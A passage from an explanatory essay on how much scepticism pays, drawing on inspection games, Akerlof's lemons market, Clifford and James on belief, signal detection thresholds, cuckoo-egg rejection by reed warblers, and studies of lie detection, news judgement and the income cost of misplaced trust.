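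The receivers would have earned more by discounting the messages more heavily, but ignoring them altogether would have discarded real information. People can learn to play the equilibrium with enough practice in an unchanging game. Crawford's simple rules describe how people think in situations that are new to them, and an adversary can often choose such a situation.

A long acquaintance brings a different risk. Crawford summarises a 1985 theory by Joel Sobel in which the listener doesn't know whether the speaker is a friend or an enemy. Friends always tell the truth, and enemies do too until a lie is valuable enough to be worth losing their good reputation. The selfish partner in the trust game followed much the same plan.

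### Why checking does not eliminate cheating

A listener who can check a claim has less need to guess at the speaker's motives. Game theorists use a model called the inspection game to study how often people check and how often others cheat. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys the model's uses in arms control, auditing and environmental monitoring.

One party decides whether to cheat, and the other decides whether to check without knowing the first party's choice. A cheat gains g if nobody checks and loses p if caught. The checker gives up c each time she checks and avoids a loss of L when she finds a cheat. If she always checked, nobody would cheat and her checks would be a waste. But everybody would cheat if she never checked, so in equilibrium both parties must be unpredictable.

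She checks with the probability q that makes cheating and honesty equally rewarding. A cheat's average gain, (1 − q)g, must equal his average penalty, qp, which gives

q = g/(g + p).

Cheating must be just common enough for a check to pay for itself. If x is the probability of cheating, a check saves xL on average and costs c, so

x = c/L.

With c = 2 and L = 100, people cheat 2% of the time. The table shows what happens when the penalty or the cost of a check changes, if a cheat stands to gain 10:

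| Penalty | Cost of a check | How often she checks | How often people cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2 | 20% | 2% |
| 90 | 2 | 10% | 2% |
| 40 | 0.5 | 20% | 0.5% |

A higher penalty reduces checking but doesn't change how often people cheat. It may deter some cheats at first, but checks then catch too few cheats to be worthwhile, so the checker makes fewer of them until cheating is worth the risk again. When the penalty rises from 40 to 90, the number of cheats who get away with it rises from 1.6 to 1.8 in every 100 encounters.

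*Penalty has no Impact on Crime* (Tsebelis, 1990) describes a game between criminals and the police. Its conclusion contradicts the economist Gary Becker's famous result that the best deterrent combines maximum penalties with minimal effort at detection. As Spengler explains, Tsebelis argued that Becker's result holds only if the police don't adjust their efforts to what criminals do. The gambler in the rough bar likewise faced a fixed base rate of crooked propositions, whereas the base rate in the inspection game depends on how much effort it takes to check.

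The checker does much better if she can commit in advance to a rate of checking. Von Stengel (2014) proves in *Recursive Inspection Games* that she should commit to the same rate as before, and that the other party will then behave honestly. With a penalty of 40, she commits to checking 20% of the time, or very slightly more to remove any temptation, and loses 0.4 per encounter. Without the commitment she loses 2 per encounter, whether through checking or through undetected cheating. Once she can commit, higher penalties also help her. At 90, she needs to check only 10% of the time and loses 0.2.

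An inspector who commits to checking will find the commitment hard to keep, because once nobody cheats, every check wastes money. But a potential cheat who suspects that the inspector has stopped checking will start cheating again. Von Stengel therefore has the inspector use a roulette wheel or another random device whose odds the other party can verify.

A commitment also fails when the inspections run out. Suppose an inspector has one inspection to use over two days, and the other party gains 1 from a successful violation and loses 1 if she catches him. By von Stengel's formula, she should inspect on the first day with probability 1/3. If he violates that day, he gains 1 two thirds of the time and loses 1 otherwise, for an average of 1/3. If he waits, he gains 1 whenever she has already used her inspection, which also averages 1/3. When she commits to these odds, he behaves on the first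 day but still violates on the second whenever she has no inspection left.

The result that penalties don't reduce cheating rests on several assumptions:

- The checker can check as often as she needs to. If she could check only 5% of encounters, a penalty of 40 would deter nobody, but one above 190 would deter everybody.
- She gains nothing from the penalty itself. If she kept the fine, a check that found a cheat would be worth L + p, and cheating would fall to c/(L + p).
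- A check always finds a cheat and never accuses an honest person.
- Both sides know what is at stake for the other and have had time to adjust.

Theorists disagree about how much these details matter. Tsebelis (1993) got the same result in *Penalty and Crime* from two richer models, one in which each side is unsure about the other and one with more than two strategies. *Does Punishment Matter?* rebuilds the game using mostly British research on offenders and finds that harsher punishment may reduce offending, but less reliably than rewards for obeying the law. Theorists dispute even the effect of giving inspectors a stronger incentive, as in Andreozzi's (2004) *Rewarding Policemen Increases Crime*.

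Penalties also matter in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025), which simulates 1,000 citizens and 100 inspectors who copy others who did better instead of calculating an equilibrium. Crime nearly always died out when penalties were either very high or barely above the gain from crime. Moderate penalties were the most likely to end with everybody a criminal. With extremely few inspectors, the penalty stopped mattering, and crime that was rare at the start took over because the inspectors soon stopped inspecting.

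Extreme outcomes are inevitable in their model because people can only copy what somebody else is doing. Once the last criminal has reformed, crime can never return, even if all inspections stop. But a real population always contains somebody who might try it. The simulations are therefore weak evidence that high penalties could eliminate cheating for good, though they do show that penalties can matter while people are still adjusting.

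### Who pays for the buyers' caution

People who can't check at all may protect themselves by offering less or by refusing to trade. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"* (American slang for bad cars), showed that this can destroy a market in which nearly everybody could have gained.

Suppose a sound used car is worth $8,000 to its owner and $10,000 to a buyer, while a wreck is worth nothing to anyone. Buyers can't tell them apart, and every seller says his car is sound. Competition among buyers drives the price up to what a car is worth to them on average.

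| Share of wrecks | Price | Honest seller's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $10,000 | $2,000 |
| 10% | $9,000 | $1,000 |
| 20% | $8,000 | $0 |
| 25% | $7,500 at most | Honest owners don't sell |

When 10% of the cars are wrecks, buyers break even because the lower price makes up for the wrecks they buy. The honest sellers pay for the fraud. In a market of 100 cars, each of the 90 honest sellers receives $1,000 less than the car is worth to a buyer, and the ten crooks collect that $90,000.

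If 25% of the cars are wrecks, a car is worth $7,500 on average, so buyers won't pay the $8,000 that honest owners need to sell. The honest owners keep their cars, only wrecks are left for sale, and the price falls to zero, so the crooks earn nothing either. Buyers and sellers together lose the $150,000 they would have gained from the 75 honest sales. The buyers are right to refuse at $8,000, even though three out of four of their refusals are false rejections of sound cars.

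In Akerlof's own example, the cars vary gradually in quality. Owners value their cars at anything from $0 to $20,000, with every value equally likely, and buyers value each car at 50% more than its owner does. At a price of $10,000, only owners who value their cars at less than that will sell. Their cars are worth an average of $5,000 to them and $7,500 to buyers, so nobody will pay $10,000. If the price falls to $7,500, the owners of the better cars drop out too, and the remaining cars are worth an average of only $5,625 to buyers. The same thing happens at any price, because the cars on offer are always worth an average of three quarters of the price to buyers. No car is sold, although every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

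Buyers in Akerlof's model can't tell honest sellers from dishonest ones, because sellers can only claim that their products are good. Milgrom's sellers would avoid this problem because they can prove their products' quality at no cost.

Akerlof saw the same pattern in Indian credit markets, where large city banks charged their best customers 6 to 10% interest while village moneylenders charged 15, 25 or even 50%. An outsider who borrowed from the banks and undercut the moneylenders would attract the borrowers least likely to repay. The moneylender could avoid them because he knew everybody personally, and reliable borrowers whom the banks didn't know had to pay his rates. The example illustrates the theory but doesn't test it, because a moneylender without competitors could also charge high rates to borrowers he trusted completely.

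The inspection game applies again when a buyer can have a car checked. If a mechanic charges $200 and a wreck would cost the buyer about $10,000, the share of wrecks should settle at around 2%, provided that sellers caught with a wreck face some penalty. Buyers' caution would then cost honest sellers only about $200 each.

Akerlof also describes arrangements that spare the buyer from checking. Licences certify that a doctor or a barber has met a standard. Brand names let disappointed customers retaliate by not buying again, which may be why American chain restaurants cluster along highways between cities, where few diners know the local restaurants. A guarantee moves the risk to the seller, and an honest seller can afford to offer one because his cars seldom break down.

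## How much scepticism is best in principle?

Guarantees, brand names and mechanics cover only some of the claims and offers people meet. For the rest, a person must decide how much evidence to demand before believing a claim or accepting an offer. Two nineteenth-century writers gave opposite answers because they disagreed about whether it is worse to be deceived or to be too sceptical.

### Clifford's rule and James's reply

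In *The Ethics of Belief*, the British mathematician W. K. Clifford describes a shipowner about to send an old ship to sea full of emigrants. The owner doubts that the ship is safe, but an overhaul would be expensive. He talks himself into sincerely believing that she is safe, and collects the insurance when she sinks. Clifford holds him guilty of the passengers' deaths because he had no right to that belief on the evidence he had, and says he would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely. Clifford concludes that "it is wrong always, everywhere, and for anyone, to believe anything upon insufficient evidence." Oliveira, in *Clifford, William Kingdon*, says Clifford first presented the essay in 1876 and calls the rule a moralised version of evidentialism, the view that people should believe only what their evidence supports.

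In *The Will To Believe* (1897), the American philosopher William James replied to Clifford that anyone seeking knowledge has two duties, to believe truths and to avoid errors. A person who believes nothing avoids every error but also misses every truth. James thought that no evidence could settle how to weigh one duty against the other. In his view, someone who would rather have no belief than a false one is showing how much he fears being duped. James shared that fear but thought that "worse things than being duped may happen to a man in this world". He compared Clifford to a general who tells his soldiers to stay out of battle forever rather than risk a single wound.

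James agreed that it is wise to wait for evidence when nothing depends on a quick decision, which he thought was nearly always the case in science. But when an opportunity may pass, waiting can lose it. A man who keeps putting off proposing to a woman because he can't be sure she will prove an angel loses her as surely as if he had married somebody else.

Doubting something can also make it false. James describes a train full of individually brave passengers who let a few robbers loot them. The robbers can count on one another, while each passenger expects to be shot before anyone backs him up. If the passengers believed that they would all rise together, they would, and nobody would try to rob trains. Their false rejection of one another's courage does more harm than missing one truth, because it prevents the joint resistance they doubted would happen.

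In practice, Clifford and James were closer than their slogans suggest. Clifford allowed people to act on probabilities when they had too little evidence for belief, partly because the results might supply the missing evidence. Someone who follows Clifford can therefore place a small order with a new supplier while still unconvinced that it is reliable. But James took full belief to mean a willingness to act irrevocably, and some choices, such as boarding the ship, cannot be tried on a small scale first.

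### A price for each error

*Jamesian epistemology formalised* (2015), by the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, turns James's two duties into a calculation, with forerunners in the work of Carl Hempel and Isaac Levi in the 1960s. A true belief is worth R, a false belief costs W, and suspending judgement is worth nothing either way. If a claim has probability q of being true, believing it is worth qR − (1 − q)W on average. This is at least zero when

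q ≥ W/(R + W).

If a false belief is twice as bad as a true one is good, a person should believe whatever is at least two thirds likely. If it is 19 times as bad, she should wait until she is 95% sure.

The formula doesn't determine how large W should be compared with R, so James and Clifford could both use it and still disagree. In *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality*, Pettigrew (2022) defends permissivism, the view that people with the same evidence can rationally hold different beliefs.

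However, some choices of R and W have odd results. If R is 2 and W is 1, the threshold is one third, and a person should believe both that a fair coin will land heads and that it will land tails. One belief will be true and score 2, and the other will be false and lose 1, which is better than suspending judgement on both. To avoid such contradictory beliefs, she must treat a false belief as at least as bad as a true one is good.

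Even a strict person can end up with inconsistent beliefs. Suppose that W is three times R and that exactly one of nine equally likely suspects committed a crime. Each suspect has a one in nine chance of being guilty, so she should disbelieve in the guilt of each, though she knows one of them is guilty. Philosophers call this kind of result the lottery paradox.

The formula also needs a probability, but James was most interested in questions where the evidence gives little guidance. For these, Pettigrew uses a rule that considers only the best and worst outcomes and gives the best one a weight of λ, which measures the person's optimism. Belief then beats suspended judgement when λR is greater than (1 − λ)W, so the same fraction, W/(R + W), now sets how optimistic a person must be to believe. Fear of error can therefore affect her decision in two ways, through how bad she considers being wrong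 and through how much weight she gives the worst case.

A Cliffordian can accept the formula and reply that James left most of the harm out of W. The shipowner was insured and lost nothing by his false belief, but the emigrants were harmed, and he had no right to set the threshold for belief by his own losses alone. Clifford also thought that every careless belief weakens the habit of testing claims, so the harm extends well beyond that belief.

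Clifford's most interesting argument is that if a man doesn't care whether what he hears is true, his friends will stop caring whether what they tell him is true, and he will surround himself with falsehood and fraud. In the formula, the man's readiness to believe lowers q for the claims he hears later.

These replies support a high threshold for belief, but not Clifford's rule. A large W still allows belief at some probability below certainty, and Clifford doesn't estimate how much harm one careless belief does. If one more careless belief about a small matter adds very little harm, there is little reason to guard against it. Clifford himself would not have settled the matter by adding up consequences, since he condemned the shipowner even if the ship arrived safely.

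### From suspicion to a decision

A listener rarely knows the probability that a particular offer is deceptive, but she has an impression based on cues such as a nervous manner or a price that seems too low. Signal detection theory shows how to turn this impression into a decision. In the simplest version, every offer produces some level of suspicion. Suspicion averages 0 for honest offers and d′ for deceptive ones, and in both cases it follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The curves overlap because some honest sellers fidget and some swindlers are calm. The larger d′ is, the better she can tell honest offers from deceptive ones.

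*Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, a 2025 paper on what people notice when they aren't paying attention, gives the usual way to calculate d′ from a person's record:

d′ = z(H) − z(F).

Here H is the share of deceptive offers that she refuses, F is the share of honest offers that she refuses, and z converts each share into standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. The gambler who refused 7 of 10 crooked propositions and 18 of 90 honest ones had a d′ of 0.52 + 0.84, or about 1.4. His d′ was about 1.3 after he became more careful, and 2.1 after he started weighing the peanuts.

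To find the best threshold, let p be the base rate of deception, G the gain from accepting an honest offer and L the loss from accepting a deceptive one. Refusing an offer brings neither. The likelihood ratio is how many times likelier a deceptive offer is than an honest one to arouse this much suspicion. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the offer is deceptive are p/(1 − p) times the likelihood ratio. She should refuse when these odds, multiplied by L, exceed G:

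likelihood ratio > (1 − p)G / (pL).

This is Pettigrew's rule with G in place of R and L in place of W. In both, she accepts when the probability of honesty is at least L/(G + L).

Suppose that 1% of offers are deceptive, an honest one is worth 1 and a deceptive one costs 20. She should refuse when the likelihood ratio exceeds 0.99/0.20, or 4.95. With bell curves, the likelihood ratio at suspicion s is e^(d′s − d′²/2), so she refuses when

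s > d′/2 + ln(4.95)/d′.

If her d′ is 2, the threshold is 1.80, just below the average deceptive offer. The table compares this policy with others by their average cost per offer, relative to someone who never makes a mistake.

| Policy with d′ = 2 | Deceptions missed | Honest offers refused | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believe everyone | 100% | 0% | 0.20 |
| Best threshold | 42% | 3.6% | 0.12 |
| Miss only 1% of deceptions | 1% | 63% | 0.62 |
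| Refuse everyone | 0% | 100% | 0.99 |

Under the best policy, she would accept more than two in five deceptive offers. Out of 10,000 offers, she would accept 42 deceptive ones and refuse about 356 honest ones. Catching 41 more deceptions would save her 820, but she would have to refuse about 5,860 more honest offers worth 1 each. She would then lose three times as much as she would by believing everyone.

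Better discrimination is worth far more than extra strictness. With a d′ of 4, her best threshold misses 5.5% of deceptions and refuses 0.8% of honest offers, and the cost falls to about 0.02. Reducing misses to 1% would then raise the cost to only 0.05. With a d′ of 1, the best threshold misses 86% of deceptions and costs 0.19, so she might as well believe everyone. When deception is this rare, a poor judge of honesty should be more trusting than a good one, because most of the people a poor judge suspects are honest.

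In *Better Decisions through Science*, Swets, Dawes and Monahan recommend improving yes-or-no decisions in medicine and industry both by raising accuracy and by choosing a threshold that finds true cases without causing too many false alarms. They complain that many fields do neither.

### Rare deceptions and high stakes

The best threshold depends strongly on both the base rate and the stakes. In the table below, d′ is 2 and an honest offer is always worth 1.

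| Base rate | Loss per deception | Deceptions missed | Honest offers refused | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 20 | 83% | 0.2% | 0.02 |
| 1% | 20 | 42% | 3.6% | 0.12 |
| 10% | 20 | 8% | 27% | 0.41 |
| 50% | 20 | 0.6% | 69% | 0.41 |
| 1% | 100 | 16% | 16% | 0.32 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 1.6% | 56% | 0.71 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.05% | 90% | 0.94 |

In the last row she should refuse nine in ten honest offers, although 99% of all offers are honest. Using her judgement lowers her average loss per offer by only 0.05 compared with refusing every offer. If her d′ were 4, she should refuse only 20% of honest offers, and her average loss would be 0.28. High stakes therefore justify refusing almost everything when the reasoner is also a poor judge of the offers. If she couldn't tell honest offers from deceptive ones at all, she should accept every offer when the loss from a deception is below 99 and refuse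 every offer when it is above 99.

These extreme cases depend on the far ends of the bell curves, where a reasoner has almost no experience to go by. She would need thousands of known deceptions to check that she misses only 0.05% of them. If a few swindlers can imitate honesty perfectly, she can stop them only by refusing everyone. With a loss of 10,000, even one swindler in a thousand getting through would matter.

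Refusing everyone is also right when honest offers are rare or worth little. The son in Runyon's story loses almost nothing by never betting on the jack of spades, because hardly anyone offers that bet unless they have rigged the deck.

A very large promised gain has the opposite effect, because raising G lowers how much evidence she needs. The French mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that people should stake everything on belief in God, since an infinite gain outweighs any finite loss. James points out that the Mahdi, a redeemer whom many Muslims await, could write a letter promising infinite happiness on the same terms. He adds that the letter would not move his audience, because they don't see the Mahdi as a live possibility. His reply is true of the audience but doesn't explain what is wrong with the letter.

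Part of the explanation is that a deceiver can choose G. Suppose that 99% of letters promising a fortune are fraudulent and each fraud costs the reader 20. She should then answer them all if an honest one is worth more than 1,980. But a swindler can promise 2,000 as easily as 100, so she shouldn't use the same base rate for both promises. If the odds of fraud rise at least in proportion to the sum promised, a bigger promise never gives her more reason to accept.

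### When the adversary knows the threshold

The calculation treats p and d′ as fixed, but an adversary can change both. Suppose every deceiver learns that she refuses offers when her suspicion reaches 1.80, and keeps it to 1.7. She then misses every deception and still refuses 3.6% of honest offers, for a cost of 0.24, which is higher than if she had believed everyone.

She can be stricter by lowering the threshold, but deceivers may then imitate honest offers more closely. Strictness still helps if closer imitation takes them more effort or money, or forces them to ask for less, as a more cautious judge forced the prosecutor to choose a more informative investigation. She can also make her threshold hard to learn by checking some offers at random, as the inspector does.

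Clifford warns that credulity raises p, the base rate of deception. If believing everyone attracted enough swindlers to raise p from 1% to 3.1%, that policy would lose 0.62 per offer, as much as the strict policy that misses only 1% of deceptions. But even at a base rate of 3.1%, the best threshold misses 22% of deceptions, refuses 11% of honest offers and loses only 0.24 per offer. Clifford could therefore be right that credulity breeds deceivers, even if the strictest policy is not the best response.

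### A dealer who cannot tell experts from other customers

A reasoner who can't discriminate has another option if she sets the terms of trade. In 1985 the economists Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom modelled a market maker, a dealer who always quotes one price for selling a share and another for buying it. In a simple version, the share will turn out to be worth 0 or 1, with even odds. A fraction μ of her customers know which. The rest buy or sell with equal probability for reasons of their own, such as needing cash.

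If she bought and sold at 0.5, she would break even with the ordinary customers and lose 0.5 to every informed one. Instead, she works out what the share is worth given that somebody wants to buy it. If it is worth 1, all the informed customers and half of the others want to buy. If it is worth 0, only half of the others do. The probability that it is worth 1, given that a customer wants to buy, is therefore

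(μ + (1 − μ)/2) / (μ + (1 − μ)/2 + (1 − μ)/2) = (1 + μ)/2.

This is her selling price. By the same reasoning, her buying price is (1 − μ)/2, so the gap between the two, called the spread, is μ.

With 10% informed customers, she sells at 0.55 and buys at 0.45. Out of 100 customers, the ten informed ones gain 0.45 each and the other 90 lose an average of 0.05 each. Both totals are 4.5, so she breaks even, although she loses to every informed customer and never identifies one. She applies the lesson of the cider bet before anyone makes an offer, by setting prices that account for what a customer's wish to trade reveals.

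She also learns from each trade. After selling one share, she thinks it 55% likely to be worth 1, so she raises her selling price to about 0.60 and her buying price to about 0.50 for the next customer. If many customers in a row want to buy, the price approaches 1 and the experts have little left to gain.

The method requires a good estimate of μ. If she believes that 5% of customers are informed when 10% are, she charges half the spread she needs and loses 2.5 on every 100 trades. It also requires enough ordinary customers who will accept worse prices. As μ grows, ordinary customers who can put off trading will stay away, which leaves her with a larger share of informed customers and forces her to widen the spread again. Akerlof's market for used cars fails in a similar way. A person deciding whether to trust one surgeon has no customers over whom to spread her possible loss.

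### Reed warblers and cuckoo eggs

A cuckoo visits a reed warbler's nest for less than ten seconds, removes one egg and lays a similar one. The cuckoo chick hatches first and pushes out everything else in the nest. The warbler can only keep a suspicious egg or remove it. Removing it may save the brood, but the warbler may also throw out its own egg by mistake.

Nicholas Davies, Michael Brooke and Alex Kacelnik worked out in 1996 when removing such an egg pays. Davies (1999), in *Cuckoos and cowbirds versus hosts*, gives the figures. The table shows how many of its own eggs a warbler can expect to keep and raise:

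| | Cuckoo egg in the nest | No cuckoo egg |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts every egg | 0 | 4 |
| Rejects a suspicious egg | 1.75 | 3.64 |

When there is a cuckoo egg in the nest, a warbler that tries to reject it picks out the right egg 70% of the time. It then keeps an average of 2.5 of its own eggs, because it cracks some while removing the cuckoo's. The other 30% of the time, it leaves the cuckoo egg in place and loses all of its own. The calculation assumes that when there is no cuckoo egg, the warbler still mistakenly rejects an egg 30% of the time, and loses an average of 1.2 eggs when it does.

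Rejection saves 1.75 eggs when there is a cuckoo and loses 0.36 when there isn't. The gain and loss therefore balance when the base rate of cuckoos is 0.36/(0.36 + 1.75), or 17%. (Davies rounds 3.64 to 3.6 and gets 19%.) Below this rate, a warbler does better to accept every egg that resembles its own, even though it loses the whole brood if it misses a cuckoo and only an egg or so if it rejects by mistake.

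At the study sites, cuckoos laid in 22% of the nests in 1985 and 9% in 1986. Across Britain, they laid in 6%. Accepting eggs was therefore the better policy except in 1985, and the warblers accepted 97% of the model eggs that closely resembled their own. When the researchers put a stuffed cuckoo on the nest beforehand, the warblers rejected 56% of these eggs. A cuckoo at the nest makes it more likely, but not certain, that one of the eggs is hers, because cuckoos sometimes visit only to inspect.

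The warblers also became more tolerant as the danger fell. At Wicken Fen, the share of nests with cuckoo eggs dropped from 22% in 1985 to between 2% and 6% in 1995–1997. Over the same period, the share of nests where warblers rejected an obviously different egg fell from 75% to 25%. Davies thinks this second drop was too fast to be genetic, so individual birds were probably adjusting their behaviour.

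*Phenotypic plasticity in Reed Warbler defence against brood parasitism* (Lindholm 1999) describes two warbler populations that apparently discriminated between eggs equally well but had different thresholds for rejecting them. At Llangorse Lake in Wales, where cuckoos never used the warblers' nests, some birds pecked hard at a solid model egg, up to 100 times in half an hour. They had evidently recognised it as foreign, yet many then kept it. When Lindholm painted one of the birds' own eggs brown, which they could break easily, they rejected it about as often as the warblers at Wicken Fen did. The Welsh birds were apparently less willing to work at removing an odd egg, which was sensible because an odd egg at Llangorse was probably their own. Lindholm calculates that when only 1% of nests contain a cuckoo egg, a warbler does better to accept odd eggs if it wrongly rejects an egg in more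 than about 0.5% of cuckoo-free nests.

The break-even rate depends heavily on how often birds make such mistakes, which is hard to observe. Stokke, Røskaft and colleagues, in *Disappearance of eggs from non-parasitized nests of brood parasite hosts*, counted eggs that vanished from cuckoo-free nests in eight populations of seven species. They treated every loss as a mistaken rejection, although some eggs must have vanished for other reasons. Even so, the break-even rate was no higher than 1.2% in most species. It reached 7.7% in great reed warblers and 23.3% in reed warblers, depending on what share of the birds they counted as able to reject. Cuckoos were common enough for rejection to be worthwhile in every population except reed warblers in Spain. The case for accepting a suspicious egg is therefore fairly good for reed warblers but not for most other species.

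Cuckoos, like swindlers, adapt to their victims' defences. Ruiz-Raya and Soler (2020), in *Signal detection and optimal acceptance thresholds in avian brood parasite–host systems*, explain that some parasites have evolved closer imitations where hosts are good at rejecting eggs, which reduces the hosts' d′. Others punish refusal. Great spotted cuckoos destroy a magpie's clutch if their own egg has disappeared, and magpies then accept more cuckoo eggs in later breeding attempts. The formula for the best threshold assumes that refusing a deceptive offer does the refuser no harm. If the punishment harms a magpie as much as raising the cuckoo would, the magpie gains nothing by rejecting the egg, however well it can tell it from its own.

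## Do people trust too much or too little, and what does each error cost?

Reed warblers become less suspicious when cuckoos become rarer. To find out whether people set their suspicion as sensibly, psychologists have mostly studied how well people tell honest claims from deceptive ones, and economists have tried to estimate the losses these errors cause.

### Telling lies from truths

People can barely tell whether a stranger is lying by watching and listening. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of 206 reports in which 24,483 people judged others' honesty in real time, without training or special aids. In a typical study, about 40 people each judged 16 statements lasting a little under a minute. Usually half the statements were lies, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time. On average, people were right 54% of the time. They recognised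 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies, so they leaned towards belief.

Their average d′ was 0.24, compared with about 1.4 for the gambler faced with crooked propositions. Among the 292 groups for which Bond and DePaulo had percentages, the best scored 73% and the worst 31%. Chance alone accounts for nearly half of the variation among groups. Groups that caught more lies also tended to reject more truths, so the studies differed mainly in how suspicious people were, and hardly at all in how well they told lies from truths.

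Everyday liars seldom feel much shame, though many people expect a liar to fidget, avoid eye contact and look ashamed. An honest person with a lot at stake may look as tormented as people expect a liar to. Bond and DePaulo found that speakers seemed more deceptive when they had a strong motive to be believed. Levine (2021), in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, adds that a sign of lying in one person may mean nothing in another, or even indicate honesty. Nearly everybody misjudges people who lie smoothly and people who are awkward when telling the truth.

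People this bad at telling lies from truths should believe almost everyone when lies are rare. If 50 of 1,000 statements are lies, people with the average success rates above would catch about 24 of them but also reject about 370 truths. They would be right 60% of the time, compared with 95% for someone who believed everything.

The formula for the best threshold leads to the same recommendation when the stakes are moderately high. If 1% of offers are deceptive and accepting one loses 20 times what accepting an honest offer gains, a person with a d′ of 0.24 should refuse only when her suspicion is almost seven standard deviations above its average for honest offers, which in practice means she would never refuse.

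### Why belief is the default

Levine's truth-default theory holds that people normally accept a statement without considering whether it might be a lie, which is a stronger claim than that they lean towards belief. They consider the possibility only when something triggers suspicion. A researcher who asks "Is this person lying?" triggers it, so the 47% of lies that people caught in experiments overstates the share they notice in ordinary life. Levine's favourite example is the research assistant who poses as a fellow participant in a psychology experiment. Real participants almost never suspect the trick, so their accuracy in detecting it is close to zero.

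As a graduate student, Levine found that people still leaned towards belief after he had made them suspicious. He recalls in *Truth Default Theory (TDT)* that he first attributed this to lazy thinking but later saw the tendency as useful. Conversation would hardly work if listeners doubted every sentence, and most people are honest most of the time. He thinks trust is better where honesty is common and being fooled does little harm, and suspicion is better where deception is common or especially harmful. This agrees with the threshold formula.

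A default of trust is cruder than the formula, though, because it doesn't make people more careful when the stakes rise, as the formula does. People who rely on it stay trusting until something seems wrong, and a competent swindler takes care to avoid raising suspicion.

Levine reports that people do much better than 54% when they can check facts, consider the speaker's motives and compare a story with what they already know, as they can outside the laboratory. The 54% figure measures how well people judge honesty from a stranger's manner, which is a poor guide to it.

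People's stated views of others are much gloomier than their default. *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments?* (Bertram, Lalot and colleagues, 2025) reports three studies. In one, 265 people living in Britain estimated on average that 37% of people would lie to them in any given interaction. The more trusting participants were no more likely to judge statements such as "Drinking alcohol decreases core body temperature" to be true. Trust in people may not have affected these judgments because the statements were not attributed to anyone. But the result was the same in the other two studies, where the statements came with social cues or in a courtroom setting. A person who is wary of strangers is therefore not necessarily hard to convince of a fact.

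### Judging the news

People are much better at telling true news headlines from false ones than at detecting lies. In *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, Pfänder and Altay combined 67 articles in which 194,438 participants from 40 countries rated the accuracy of true and false news. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average rating was about 0.60 for true news and 0.36 for false news. Cohen's d allows comparison across studies by dividing the difference between two averages by the spread of the ratings. It was 1.12 for true versus false news and is about 0.4 for lie detection.

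A perfect judge would have rated all true news 1 and all false news 0. Participants were off by 0.40 on true news and by 0.36 on false news, so they doubted the truth slightly more than they believed falsehoods. Pfänder and Altay estimate this bias towards doubt at d = 0.32.

Some of the studies recorded whether a headline suited the reader's politics. People were biased towards doubting headlines that favoured the other side (a bias of 0.58), but showed no clear bias in either direction for headlines that favoured their own. They told true from false about equally well in both cases.

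People discriminate better here partly because they can compare a headline's claim about the world with what they know, whereas a stranger's account of his own weekend gives them little to compare. The two tasks also differ in what counts as a mistake. As *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* points out, a politician isn't lying if he believes his false statement, though a fact-checker can still call it false.

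People lean towards believing strangers and doubting news, and the difference in how well they tell true from false doesn't explain why. Pfänder and Altay suggest that people expect honesty in conversation but not from the media. Trust in journalists is low in much of the world, and populist politicians have encouraged distrust. People also report trusting news less on social media. The bias towards doubt was stronger when researchers showed a headline with a picture and an introductory line, as on Facebook, than when they showed the headline alone.

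The choice of headlines may matter just as much. Nearly all the studies took their false news from fact-checking websites such as Snopes and PolitiFact. If these items were unusually easy to recognise as false, readers would make few mistakes on them, and the comparison would show a "bias towards doubt" even in people who weren't especially suspicious. Three papers avoided this problem by collecting headlines automatically as news outlets published them. Their 10,170 American participants were worse at telling true from false and leaned towards belief. The finding that readers are too sceptical therefore holds for false news that fact-checkers have picked out, but may not extend to the news people ordinarily see.

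If it does hold, the harm could be large, because most of the news people see is true. Suppose that 95 of the 100 headlines a reader sees are true, and that she rejects 40% of the true ones and believes 36% of the false ones. She then rejects 38 true headlines and believes only about two false ones. But the two false headlines could do more harm than the 38 rejections if, for example, one of them persuades her to stop taking a medicine.

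### What each error costs in income

It is hard to compare the two errors without a common unit. Butler, Giuliano and Guiso (2009), in *The Right Amount of Trust*, use income. They begin with an investor who has an endowment E, which may be money, time or ideas, and who hands an amount S to a partner. The venture produces f(S). An honest partner returns a promised share γ of this, and a cheat keeps everything. The share of honest partners is π, but the investor acts on her own belief τ about it. She chooses S to maximise

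E − S + τγf(S),

while her actual income averages

E − S + πγf(S).

She maximises her actual income if τ equals π. She invests too little if τ is below π and too much if it is above.

Suppose an investor has 100 to invest, an honest partner returns 20√S on an investment of S, and 80% of partners are honest. An investor who believes a partner is honest with probability τ should then invest 100τ².

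| Share of partners she thinks honest | Amount invested | Average income |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100 |
| 50% | 25 | 155 |
| 80% | 64 | 164 |
| 100% | 100 | 160 |

She loses 4 by believing everybody and 64 by believing nobody. If only 30% of partners were honest, she could earn at most 109, compared with 100 if she trusted nobody and 60 if she trusted everybody. Either error can be the worse one, because the loss depends on how far her belief is from the truth.

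The model also suggests a way to recognise misplaced trust in real data. If everyone judged their partners correctly, and people differed in trust only because some had more honest partners, more trusting people would always earn more. So if income falls among the most trusting, some of them probably trust too much.

Butler and colleagues looked for this pattern in European Social Survey data from 102,298 people in 32 countries between 2002 and 2011. The survey asks whether most people can be trusted, on a scale from 0 to 10. They compared people of similar education, age, family background and employment, and allowed for attitudes to risk, altruism and people's own trustworthiness. Household income peaked among those who answered 7. It was 7.3% lower among those who answered 10 and about 14% lower among those who answered 0, which is roughly what a college degree was worth in the same data.

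The best answer presumably depends on where a person lives, so Butler and colleagues also estimated it separately for each country. It was about 2.6 plus 0.8 times the country's average answer, or 6.6 where the average is 5. The best answer was above the average in every country, so the typical person trusted less than would have maximised their income.

Most people's mistakes cost them little, because the estimated loss grows with the square of the mistake. An answer two points from the best one costs about 2% of income, and an answer five points away costs about 12.5%. The estimated loss was less than 1.6% for half of the people surveyed and more than 13% for a tenth of them. Most of that tenth were very distrustful people living among fairly trustworthy ones.

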